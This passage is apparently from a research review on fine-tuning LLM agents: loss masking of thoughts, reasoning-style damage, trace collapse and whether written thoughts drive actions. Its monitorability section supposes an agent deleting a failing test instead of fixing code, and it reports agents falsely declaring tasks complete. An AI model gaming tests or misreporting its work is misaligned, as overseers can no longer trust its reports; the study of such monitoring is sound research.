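Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents*, found the opposite with much smaller students. Their loss compares the probabilities that teacher and student assign to every possible next token, where SFT uses only the token that the teacher wrote. With $p_T$ for the teacher and $p_S$ for the student, it is

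$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_r \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{thoughts}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big) + \lambda_a \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{actions}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big).$$

Setting $\lambda_r = 0$ gives a version of the masked-thought loss, since the thoughts remain in the context. Setting $\lambda_a = 0$ trains only on the thoughts. Liu and colleagues tried both on the household game ALFWorld, using a 340-million-parameter GPT-2 student and a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 teacher that solved 71.2% of the games. The paper reports two sets of ablations.

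| Weight on thoughts : weight on actions | Success, first set | Success, second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| 2 : 1 | – | 56.1% |
| 0.5 : 1 | – | 55.8% |
| 1 : 0 | 52.7% | 53.4% |
| 0 : 1 | 49.5% | 52.7% |

Removing the loss on thoughts lowered performance by 6.8 points in one set of experiments and 3.6 in the other. The two sets should agree where their settings match, but their results for training on actions alone differ by 3.2 points, even though the paper calls the variation between random seeds negligible. Both loss terms appear to help, but the size of each effect is unclear.

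The strangest result is that the student trained only on thoughts solved more than half of the games, without any loss on the commands it had to issue. A small GPT-2 model is unlikely to know ALFWorld's commands from pretraining. It may have learned them from thoughts that name the next step, or from some earlier preparation, since the paper mentions in passing that the students were "initialized for ALFWorld and WebShop".

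Liu and colleagues also compared the two-part loss with an ordinary token-by-token loss on three benchmarks, using students of up to 7 billion parameters. Students trained with the two-part loss scored 3.6 to 5.5 points higher in every comparison. With equal weights, the two parts add up to a single sum over all agent tokens, so the advantage must come from something else. They explain it by saying that each part compares probabilities only within its own vocabulary, one for reasoning and one for actions, with no tokens in common. But in their example, the word "tray" occurs in both the thought and the command. These experiments support training on both parts, but they do not establish why separating them helps.

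### An action loss with a penalty on drift

Sandha and colleagues started from Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter open model from NVIDIA, and released their version, Smaug-Nemotron-3.5, in October 2026. In their view, the base model already reasoned well and failed through its actions, for example by repeating a step that had not worked or declaring an unfinished task complete. Their data contained about twice as many thought tokens as action tokens, so an ordinary loss would mostly have taught the teacher's style of reasoning. Their loss is

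$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{actions}} -\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) \;+\; \beta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} \left(e^{R_k} - 1 - R_k\right),$$

$$R_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{thoughts of } k} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of action tokens in one training step, $N$ the number of thinking tokens, and $n_k$ the number of thinking tokens in trajectory $k$. $R_k$ is the average amount by which the thinking tokens have become less probable than under the base model. The penalty is zero when $R_k = 0$ and grows roughly as $R_k^2/2$ whether $R_k$ is positive or negative. With $\beta = 100$, the value they used, an average drift of 0.1 nats per token adds about 0.5 to the loss, while a drift of 0.003 adds about 0.0005.

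Penalties on single tokens mostly picked up numerical noise, so the penalty applies to the average over a trajectory, where a rise on some tokens can cancel a fall on others. The penalty also measures only how the model predicts the teacher's thoughts, which may differ from the thoughts the model writes on its own.

The penalty stayed below 0.5% of the loss. Sandha and colleagues describe it as a guard, and attribute the model's stable thinking mainly to the fact that the loss had no likelihood term for the thoughts and the update was small. The teacher's thoughts became slightly more probable, by about 0.001 nats per token, although no term in the loss rewarded this.

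In the same test setup, the released model scored 5.8 points higher than the base model on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On four other coding benchmarks, it beat the base model's reported scores by 1.2 to 2.7 points, and no score on general tests of reasoning, instruction following or vision fell by more than 0.4 points. The gain can't be attributed to the mask alone, because Sandha and colleagues also made a change unrelated to thoughts.

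NVIDIA distributes the weights as 16-bit numbers. Rounding often erases a small update to such a number, and here only 2.6% of the adapted weights changed. Sandha and colleagues therefore rounded the weights at every training step and computed the loss on the rounded model, imitating the arithmetic of the software that would run it. As a control, they trained another model on the same data in the same order, with the same action loss and penalty, but rounded its weights only at the end.

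| Measure | Base model | Control | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 score | 63.3 | 63.5 | 69.1 |
| Tasks wrongly declared complete, out of 89 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 19.8 |
| Correct share of completion claims | 69.7% | 68.5% | 75.5% |
| Reasoning tokens per call (median) | 2,144 | 2,001 | 2,055 |
| Runs that repeated a failed step | 45.4% | 37.6% | 36.8% |
| Runs with no fault found | 15.5% | 17.9% | 23.0% |

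A language model judged the last two measures by reading whole runs on 58 of the tasks. The control, which had the same mask as the released model, scored 70.5 on SWE-bench Verified, slightly below the 71.1 that NVIDIA reports for the base model. The released model scored 72.3. Both fine-tuned models repeated failed steps less often than the base model, even in runs that succeeded. This looks like a real effect of imitating the teacher's actions, but a full loss might have produced it too.

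The choice of checkpoint also favoured the released model. Sandha and colleagues picked that model's checkpoint from four candidates by testing them on a subset of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and took the control from the same step without testing alternatives. They also trained a version in a more compressed format and chose its checkpoint before any evaluation. It scored 64.0 on Terminal-Bench, against NVIDIA's 62.8 for the corresponding base model, though the coarser format also limited which weights could change.

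### The argument for masking thoughts

One argument for masking thoughts is that they are often longer than actions, so much of the full loss comes from text that never reaches the environment. A developer can correct this imbalance without a mask by giving actions a higher weight. Liu and colleagues found that varying the ratio between 0.5 : 1 and 2 : 1 barely affected success, and only a weight of zero clearly reduced it. Thought length alone therefore justifies adjusting the weight on thoughts but not removing them from the loss.

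Masking also relies on the student already reasoning well enough to produce its own thoughts. This is plausible for Nemotron-3.5 and for Qwen3.5 with thinking switched on, but much less so for Llama-3.1-8B, which solved under 1% of *TimeWarp*'s tasks before training. Even a good reasoner may lack a habit that the task requires, such as writing down a price before leaving the page. If the loss excludes the teacher's notes, the student gets no direct training in taking them.

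Another premise is that copying the teacher's thoughts would make the student's reasoning worse. The full-loss results of Ouajdi and colleagues support this, but their rationales came from a writer who already knew the answer. The reasoning model in *TimeWarp* also failed to improve on its untrained score, but it scored 23.7% when trained on the teacher's thoughts and actions, against 12.6% when trained on actions alone. A masked run might have beaten both. Where the thoughts are poor, a developer can also replace them, for example with the student's own reasoning from successful runs.

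The student must then be able to apply what it learned from acting after the teacher's thoughts when it acts after its own. In the two-thought example it could not, because it rarely wrote the thought that led to the right edit. Transfer is more likely for habits that suit almost any line of reasoning. Sandha and colleagues' data contain many such habits. In 99% of their trajectories the first command explores the code or files, and 79% of submissions follow a test run. Transfer is less likely for an action that depends on a particular insight, such as opening the right file out of 200. If the teacher's thought names the next command, the command is easy to predict and the student learns little from the action loss.

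Finally, supporters of masking expect it to leave the student's reasoning intact, but a mask alone does not guarantee this. Sandha and colleagues provide the best evidence that masking preserves reasoning, since the number of reasoning tokens per call hardly changed. However, their update was very small, and the length of a thought is a poor measure of its quality. Ouajdi and colleagues made three passes over their data without a drift penalty and did not measure how the masked students' thoughts changed.

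### Why the studies disagree

The designs differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Students | When the teacher's thoughts were written | Alternative to training on them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TimeWarp* | Two ordinary models and one reasoning model, 4B–8B | While acting, with a plan and the expected answer | Removing them | Training on thoughts did better |
| Ouajdi and colleagues | Qwen3.5 with thinking, 4B and 9B | After the tool calls | Keeping them without loss | Masking did better |
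| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2, 340M | While acting | Keeping them without loss | Training on thoughts did better |
| Sandha and colleagues | Nemotron-3.5, 120B | While acting | Keeping them with a drift penalty | No full-loss run |

A student whose training text contains no thoughts learns to stop thinking, but one trained with masked thoughts can go on thinking in its own way. Removing thoughts can therefore do harm in cases where masking them would help, so the results of *TimeWarp* and of Ouajdi and colleagues are compatible. The results of Ouajdi and colleagues do conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who also kept the thoughts in the context and changed only the loss.

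One likely reason is the student's ability before training. GPT-2 was never trained to reason before acting, so masking the thoughts leaves it without training in that skill. Qwen3.5 already had the skill, and the full loss pushed it towards the different reasoning in the trajectories. The two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models in *TimeWarp* support this explanation, since they trained on identical trajectories and only the one without a reasoning habit improved. The full loss also did more damage at 9B than at 4B, possibly because the larger model started with better reasoning that the training could degrade.

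The origin and length of the thoughts may matter as much. Liu and colleagues' teacher wrote each thought before acting on it, and their students' reasoning in ALFWorld averaged about ten tokens. Copying such a short thought displaces little of a model's own reasoning. Nemotron-3.5 writes around 2,000 reasoning tokens per call, so imitating a brief rationale could replace most of its reasoning.

The measures of success differ too. Liu and colleagues counted solved games, and *TimeWarp* counted completed tasks, allowing up to 30 steps per task. Ouajdi and colleagues found their largest effect in the share of tasks answered within eight turns, which penalises a student for extra searching even when it is useful. Their word-overlap and number-matching scores also favoured masking, but at 9B the difference in matched numbers (8.25% against 6.35%) is close to the standard error of either figure.

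None of the four studies varied the student and the source of the thoughts separately, so they cannot show which matters more. The evidence for masking is strongest where a capable reasoning model would otherwise learn from thoughts added afterwards, and weakest for small models that have not yet learned to reason before they act.

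## How imitation changes the way a reasoning model thinks

A student that already reasons well can get worse after SFT for two reasons. If the training text contains another model's reasoning, the student may adopt that model's style, which it uses less skilfully than its own. If the text contains no reasoning, the student may stop thinking before it answers. Researchers have studied both effects mainly on single-turn tasks, where the model reads one question and writes one answer, without tools or observations.

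### Reasoning in another model's style

In experiments published in May 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models (the students) on other models' (the teachers') answers to ordinary chat requests. Most students had no separate thinking mode and wrote any reasoning as part of the answer. The researchers then tested the students on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Scores mostly held up on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that the students answered with a single token. Some students did much worse on competition mathematics, which requires long reasoning, and their scores fell most on the hardest problems. The drop varied greatly between student-teacher pairs. Removing the few mathematics problems from the chat data made no difference.

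The researchers considered four explanations for the students' loss of ability, one of which was that they were imitating weaker teachers. But Qwen students also lost ability after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models. Across all teacher-student pairs, the trend line predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally good.

The damage correlated only weakly with how improbable the teacher's text was for the student. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher were more improbable than its chat answers, yet training on them did much less harm. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that fitting such improbable text disrupted the student's weights.

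The researchers also tested whether SFT impairs the student everywhere, as random noise added to the weights would. They trained students on an equal mixture of the students' own answers, labelled mode A, and the teacher's answers, labelled mode B. The students then reasoned normally in mode A and badly in mode B, so the original ability was still in the weights.

The researchers favour the fourth explanation, that the student adopts reasoning habits it has not practised. Qwen models, for example, normally use headings and typeset formulas in mathematics, but stopped after training on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Five tests support this explanation to different degrees.

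| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Train the damaged student briefly on chat answers it had written before the damage | Its mathematics usually recovered quickly |
| Begin the damaged student's solutions with text from its undamaged version | A damaged Qwen model improved much faster than Llama models given the same openings |
| Train on the teacher's lists of numbers, which contain no reasoning | Much less damage |
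| Train a reasoning model on the teacher's answers with thinking switched off, then test it with thinking switched on | Less damage |
| Show examples of the teacher's answers in the prompt during training, but not during testing | Less damage in some students, little change in others |

The recovery test is the most convincing, because a few ordinary chat answers could hardly have retaught the student mathematics. But Llama-3.3-70B remained somewhat impaired when the researchers had trained all its weights, and reinforcement learning restored performance only some of the time.

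"Style" here must mean more than wording. Students trained on answers they had written themselves in the voice of a pirate lost little or no performance, except on IFEval. The harm seems to come from the way another model orders and develops its steps, but none of the tests isolates a particular feature.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) supports the same explanation. The student model, Qwen3.5-4B, was trained on responses rewritten either by GPT-4.1 or by the student. Training on its own rewrites of the same responses preserved more of the student's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and using a stronger teacher than GPT-4.1 did not remove the difference. However, the student's rewrites taught the intended behaviour less effectively.

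### When the thoughts disappear

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) show in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* that training on answers alone can teach a model to stop thinking, although the test with thinking switched off might suggest that such training is safe. They fine-tuned four reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions, whose answers included a short explanation but no separate thought. They measured how often each model wrote a valid thought, one that was complete, not empty and clearly separated from the answer. The measure does not assess whether the thought is correct.

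Training text without thoughts can take two forms. It can contain an empty thought block, with an opening and a closing marker and nothing between them, or it can omit the block. With an empty block and no mask, the loss on the student's response is

$$-\log p(\varnothing \mid h) - \log p(a \mid h, \varnothing),$$

where $h$ is now the question and $a$ the answer. The first term directly trains the student to think nothing. If the block is missing, the first token of the answer teaches much the same lesson, because the student learns to write it where a thought would normally begin.

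Twist and colleagues tested two loss masks on text with an empty thought block. The first applies the loss to the question and the answer, and the second applies it only to the answer. Both therefore drop the block's term, $-\log p(\varnothing \mid h)$. Twist and colleagues call the first mask "masked-think", but it differs from the masked-thought loss because the data contain no teacher's thought for the model to condition on.

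The table shows the percentage of responses with a valid thought, first on new chemistry questions and then on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The last column is for training text that included thoughts written by GPT-5-mini.

| Model | Before training | Empty block, no mask | No block | Block masked | Block and question masked | Teacher's thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73 / 98 | 0 / 60 | 0 / 96 | 81 / 100 | 83 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
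| Nemotron-7B | 73 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 99 | 75 / 100 | 82 / 100 | 98 / 100 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 57 / 94 | 71 / 100 | 0 / 59 | 62 / 100 | 54 / 99 | 98 / 100 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 84 / 100 | 62 / 80 | 59 / 45 | 62 / 69 | 71 / 53 | 24 / 22 |

These results are averages of two training runs, each tested on 256 questions per benchmark, with a margin of error of up to about 7 points. Both masks prevented the collapse in Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B. In Llama-R1-8B, the empty block prevented it even without a mask.

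Olmo-3-7B failed differently. Its chat template opens the thought block automatically, and after training the model often failed to close it. On GSM8K, it usually stopped in the middle of a thought, long before the length limit. Neither mask fixed this, and the teacher's thoughts made it worse. GPT-5-mini wrote those thoughts as concise summaries after seeing the correct answer, but they worked well for the other three models, so their quality alone does not explain the failure.

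Accuracy doesn't always reveal that a model has stopped producing valid thoughts. With an unmasked empty block, Qwen3-8B's score on the chemistry questions rose from 29% to 54% even though its valid thoughts disappeared. On GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 95% to 80%, but it was still right in 98% of the responses that contained a valid thought. This suggests that the model reasoned less often rather than less well, although it may have kept thinking mainly on easier questions.

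Masking also lowered accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 43% and 45% on chemistry with the two masks, compared with 54% without a mask. The masks preserved nearly all of Llama-R1-8B's thoughts on GSM8K, but its accuracy still fell from 86% to 72% and 78%, so a model can keep thinking under a mask even as its thoughts get worse.

The two sets of experiments are consistent if the May researchers computed the loss on the answers but not on an empty thought block. They probably did, because Qwen3's template puts the empty block in the prompt when thinking is switched off. Their training would then resemble training with the second mask.

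*GRADE* (2026), a study of models that evaluate AI tutors, reports a similar collapse. After fine-tuning with thinking enabled, a model wrote empty thoughts and unstructured solutions instead of the required labels, and one of its scores fell from 0.72 to 0.22. Adding more varied training data restored the score.

A lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, also helps. Twist and colleagues found that it delayed the collapse but slowed learning of the new task. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that it greatly reduces the damage specialised fine-tuning does to general capabilities. Both results agree with Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal's finding in *RL's Razor* that how much a model forgets depends on how far its predictions on the new task have moved from those of the original model.

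### Lower training loss, worse students

The teacher whose reasoning a student fits most easily can be the wrong choice, so closeness to the student's own style isn't enough to choose a teacher by. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*. They used solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems, and trained only on correct ones. Students trained on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions reached a loss of 0.2–0.3 per token, compared with about 0.6 for students trained on the gpt-oss solutions. But the DeepSeek-R1 students did worse on new problems, as these averages over five mathematics benchmarks show.

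| Student | Trained on DeepSeek-R1 | Trained on gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

Longer training did not close the gap, and neither did raising the output limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens for the three students that supported the higher limit.

The average loss was misleading because DeepSeek-R1's solutions contain more routine text. After training, Qwen3-8B had a loss below 0.1 on about three quarters of the DeepSeek-R1 tokens. On words that signal a change in the reasoning, such as "Perhaps" or "Thus", the losses were much closer than the averages, at 1.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.8 for gpt-oss.

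Li and colleagues attribute the worse results to how DeepSeek-R1 explores. A language model classified 33% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning steps as proposing a new approach, compared with 23% for gpt-oss. DeepSeek-R1 followed one proposal directly with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. The students learned this pattern and sometimes returned to approaches that had already failed.

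Two interventions support this account. Deleting a random 10% of the steps and retraining hurt students much more when the data came from gpt-oss, whose steps depend more on one another. In the second, Li and colleagues kept only the half of the DeepSeek-R1 solutions with the smallest share of steps containing words such as "Alternatively", which raised Qwen3-8B's average from 57.4% to 59.6%. Removing the longest 20% of solutions instead lowered it to 54.5%, so the benefit did not come from shorter text. But the keyword filter closed only about two fifths of the gap to gpt-oss, so either branching is at most part of the explanation or simple keywords detect it poorly.

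*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) nevertheless recommends choosing correct solutions to which the student already assigns high probability. Otherwise, small departures from the student's usual reasoning accumulate over a long solution until it reaches situations its training did not cover. This advice can be sound for choosing among one teacher's solutions to the same problem, even if average loss is a poor way to compare teachers. Li and colleagues also started from base models, which had no established way of reasoning to preserve.

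### When imitated reasoning generalises

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that SFT on mathematical reasoning transferred poorly to other subjects. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced this result after one pass over 20,480 solutions, then continued for eight passes. Scores on programming, science and instruction following first dropped, then recovered and ended above where they started. The student's responses grew very long during the drop and became shorter as its scores improved. A short experiment can therefore stop at the worst point and make imitation look less useful than it is.

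Repetition was part of what helped. With 640 updates of equal size, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA, and one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. However, *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) reports that a model trained repeatedly on the same solutions lost reasoning ability after later training on ordinary instructions, while a model that saw a new solution to each problem on every pass did not. Five updates of reasoning training restored almost all of the lost ability, which is further evidence that fine-tuning can suppress reasoning without erasing it.

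Ren and colleagues also varied the training data, using the base version of Qwen3-14B as the student. NuminaMath contains short human solutions of mixed quality. Countdown is a number puzzle that requires trial and error but little mathematical knowledge.

| Training data | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Programming | Science (GPQA) | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
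| Mathematics with long thoughts | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Same solutions without the thoughts | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown with long thoughts | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The Countdown result suggests that students can learn general procedures, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed attempt, from thoughts about another subject. The benefit depended on the student's prior ability. The 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 gained little or got worse when trained on the full mathematics data, and it learned to write long thoughts more than it learned to benefit from them. Training on the long thoughts also weakened the models' refusal of harmful requests.

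*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) likewise found that ordinary SFT generalised well when the data combined varied prompts with written reasoning. These findings do not contradict the May experiments. Ren and colleagues taught long reasoning to base models that had little of it, whereas training in the May experiments replaced the student models' practised habits with those found in short chat answers.

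### From single answers to agents

Damage from an unfamiliar style should carry over to agents, because they write new thoughts at every turn and often read their earlier ones. In *Weasel*, Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this on web agents. They kept the recorded actions but had Qwen3-8B write a new thought for each action after seeing it. On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, the untrained model succeeded on 16.4%.

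| Training steps (10,000 in each case) | Original thoughts | Student's own thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 16.5% | 18.2% |
| Chosen for relevance and variety | 17.0% | 21.2% |

The larger difference is about seven tasks, and the student's own thoughts were also longer, so style may not explain all of it. The student wrote these thoughts with hindsight, but familiar reasoning seems to have helped more than hindsight hurt. The reasoning model in *TimeWarp* fits the same pattern, as it scored lower after training than before.

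Collapse is a practical risk for agents too, because a chat template that deletes earlier thoughts can leave empty thought blocks in the training text. If the loss still includes the actions in those turns, the developer should mask the empty blocks or, better, restore the thoughts. No agent experiment described here tested masking, and its mixed results on Olmo-3-7B are a reason to count valid thoughts after training. The drift penalty of Sandha and colleagues addresses a different problem, since it limits changes to thoughts that are present in the data.

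Training on partial thoughts can be worse than training on none. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained web agents on thoughts that averaged 1,011 characters. The success rate was 41.5% with full thoughts, 33.6% without any, 31.0% when the thoughts were cut off after 500 characters and 26.8% when they were cut off after 250. A teacher with a larger thinking budget produced a student that scored only 24.4%. The paper suggests that more of this teacher's reasoning was hidden, so the student had only a summary to copy.

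The best agent is not necessarily the best teacher either. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained students on 8,100 successful trajectories from each of four teachers, all on the same tasks. The scores are for Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Turns per trajectory | Qwen3-8B student | Qwen3-32B student |
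|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Yang and colleagues' explanation for the reversal is that DeepSeek-V3.2 more often looked at a file or folder before changing it, as the agent in the `stats.py` run does with `cat stats.py`. When they removed the loss from turns with these inspections, the larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 17.2%. Removing it from the same number of random turns gave 19.1%. The difference between these two results is small, about five of 267 runs if each of the benchmark's 89 tasks ran three times. DeepSeek-V3.2's trajectories also contain about twice as many turns as Claude's, so its students had more decisions to learn from. But length alone probably doesn't explain the reversal, because students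 trained on DeepSeek-V3.2's longest successful runs did slightly worse than those trained on its shortest runs of the same tasks.

The preference for direct reasoning in mathematics is a poor rule for agents. A new idea in a mathematical solution adds only text, and the student may drop it, whereas an extra terminal command can return information the agent did not have. A filter for agent data would therefore need to distinguish thoughts that wander between plans from actions that check the facts.

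## Whether the trained thoughts decide the actions

An agent may write a thought before every action without the thought affecting the action, because the task and the history may already determine the next command. This matters to anyone who reads the thoughts to understand or supervise the agent. A thought is faithful if it reflects what determined the action. It is monitorable if a person or another model can use it to detect a behaviour of interest, such as cheating on a test.

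Suppose the agent in the `stats.py` example writes that it will delete the failing test because the test is out of date, then does so instead of repairing `mean`. If it deletes failing tests whether or not they are out of date, the stated reason is false and the thought is unfaithful. But a monitor can still catch the deletion, because the thought mentions it.

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to shorten the thoughts of three reasoning models and found a similar split. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the usual name for written reasoning.) Faithfulness, measured by how much a thought helped other models predict the answer to a related question, fell in 11 of 15 settings. Monitors could still mostly tell from the thoughts when a user's opinions or a misleading remark had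 changed an answer. In a diabetes prediction task, blood glucose was still given as the main risk factor in Olmo3-7B's thoughts, but the model's answers no longer followed glucose reliably.

Conversely, a model's reasoning may affect its answer even when monitors can't reliably judge that reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied a model that looks for security flaws in code. Removing an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random signals changed it in 5 to 11. This is borderline evidence that the stated reasoning step mattered. A jury of three language models then judged the analyses, with access to the code, the thought and a reference answer. It agreed with the human labels in 42% of cases, less than the 53% it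 would have reached by always answering "correct".

Monitorability also depends on which text the monitor reads. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which open reasoning models gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. Words related to the hint appeared only in the thought in 55.4% of cases, in both thought and answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. These counts show what a monitor could find, but not whether the hint influenced the answer through the thought.

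### Actions with and without a thought

In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu and colleagues tested what training on thoughts and actions improves. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on GPT-5.4's successful trajectories in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. At successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), they had the model choose its next action in two ways. For a reasoned action, which they call a "CoT action", the model wrote a thought first. For a direct action, which they call a "prompt action", it started with the marker that opens an action.

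During training, the actions the student chose with and without thinking improved in parallel. If training had mainly taught the student to use its thoughts, the reasoned actions should have improved more. On held-out steps, both kinds of action matched the teacher's more often as training went on, and they also matched each other more often. When the student played unfamiliar games in ALFWorld, thinking raised its success rate by about the same amount at every checkpoint. GPT-5.4 compared the two actions in identical situations and preferred the reasoned one at a steady rate. People agreed with its judgment in 93 of 100 cases.

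Thinking therefore still helped, but its benefit did not grow. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues' computer-use agent kept most of its success when it wrote only a one-line description of each action. Training on thoughts can improve an agent even if it later gets most of its actions right without writing thoughts.

The role of the thoughts can grow even if the gap stays flat. Suppose success rose from 50% to 80% without thoughts and from 60% to 90% with them. The gap would stay at 10 points, but thinking would prevent a fifth of the failures at the start and half of them at the end. The test environments also favour direct actions. The prompts in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld list the available actions, so the student only has to pick one, whereas an agent that repairs software has to write its edit from scratch.

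### Conflicting thoughts

A more direct test is to give the student a thought that conflicts with the action it would take from the prompt alone. Liu and colleagues replaced the student's thought with a randomly chosen one that had led to a different action. They kept only part of this thought, added the marker that opens an action, and recorded the student's next action.

In the `stats.py` run, the inserted thought might be that the agent should look for other files that call `mean`. The student has followed the thought if it then searches for those files, and the prompt if it edits the return statement anyway.

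Later checkpoints followed the prompt more often in all three environments. This tendency was clearest when the inserted text was short, and generally stronger on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. Earlier research on mathematics and question answering found the opposite, that fine-tuning on written reasoning made answers more sensitive to that reasoning.

The result has two possible explanations. The student may have come to rely less on its thoughts, as Liu and colleagues suggest, or it may have become better at ignoring bad ones. A randomly chosen thought may mention a tomato in a game that has none, and a competent agent should not act on it. Inserting a relevant thought with one plausible error would better distinguish the two explanations. If the student acted correctly despite the error, its thoughts would have little influence on its actions even when they fit the situation.

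### Why training may strengthen the direct route

Liu and colleagues attribute the growing reliance on the prompt to attention: most of it goes to the prompt, so the action loss mainly strengthens the route from prompt to action. In their derivation, each earlier token $i$ supplies a vector $v_i$, and the model adds these vectors together with attention weights $\alpha_{t,i}$ to predict the action token at position $t$. If $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss on that token and $\delta_t$ its gradient with respect to the weighted sum, then

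$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial v_i} = \alpha_{t,i}\,\delta_t.$$

The formula covers only one path through attention and omits, for example, the calculation of the attention weights. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured the gradient of the action loss at each token's internal representation. The prompt accounted for 73% to 85% of the total, depending on the model and environment.

Much of this imbalance reflects length. If a prompt is ten times as long as the thought and receives 80% of the attention, each thought token receives, on average, 2.5 times as much as each prompt token. Liu and colleagues deliberately use totals because a longer prompt can receive a larger share of the training signal, so they count its length as part of the imbalance. Even so, more than half of the tokens that received the most attention came from the prompt.

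But an agent can read from the prompt and still follow its thought. In the `stats.py` run, the decision to return 0 for an empty list comes from the thought, but the agent must copy `sum(xs) / len(xs)` from the earlier observation to write the edit. Attention and gradients would therefore both fall heavily on the prompt, even though the decision came from the thought.

Direct and reasoned answers did not agree more as training progressed on three benchmarks with short prompts, which covered mathematics, medicine and science. This supports the explanation based on prompt length, though the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, a hard mathematics problem often requires written steps, while the next move in a household game may be obvious from the last observation.

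### Removing part of the action loss

Liu and colleagues removed the loss on the action from a random 30% of the training examples to weaken the direct route. They kept the loss on the thought and on the marker that opens the action, so the student still learned from those examples how to write the thought and when to stop thinking.

The table gives scores for Qwen3-8B, apparently on unfamiliar tasks, averaged over three runs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour one response over another. Here it favours the right response over one taken from a different prompt. FRODO, an earlier method for making answers depend on reasoning, also uses DPO.

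| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| SFT with 30% of action losses removed | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| FRODO | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| DPO with 30% of action losses removed | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

Removing some action losses helped in every environment, but it clearly beat the alternatives only in ALFWorld. DPO alone did as well on BFCL and better on ScienceWorld, and FRODO did better on both. Combining the removal of action losses with DPO gave the best results. The same change to reinforcement learning raised scores by 2 to 8 points on unfamiliar tasks and by 0 to 4 points on familiar ones.

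The diagnostic results also changed in the expected direction. Reasoned actions generally had a larger advantage over direct actions in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld than under ordinary SFT, but the changes on BFCL were mixed. When Liu and colleagues inserted the first tenth of a conflicting thought, later checkpoints no longer followed the prompt more than earlier ones did.

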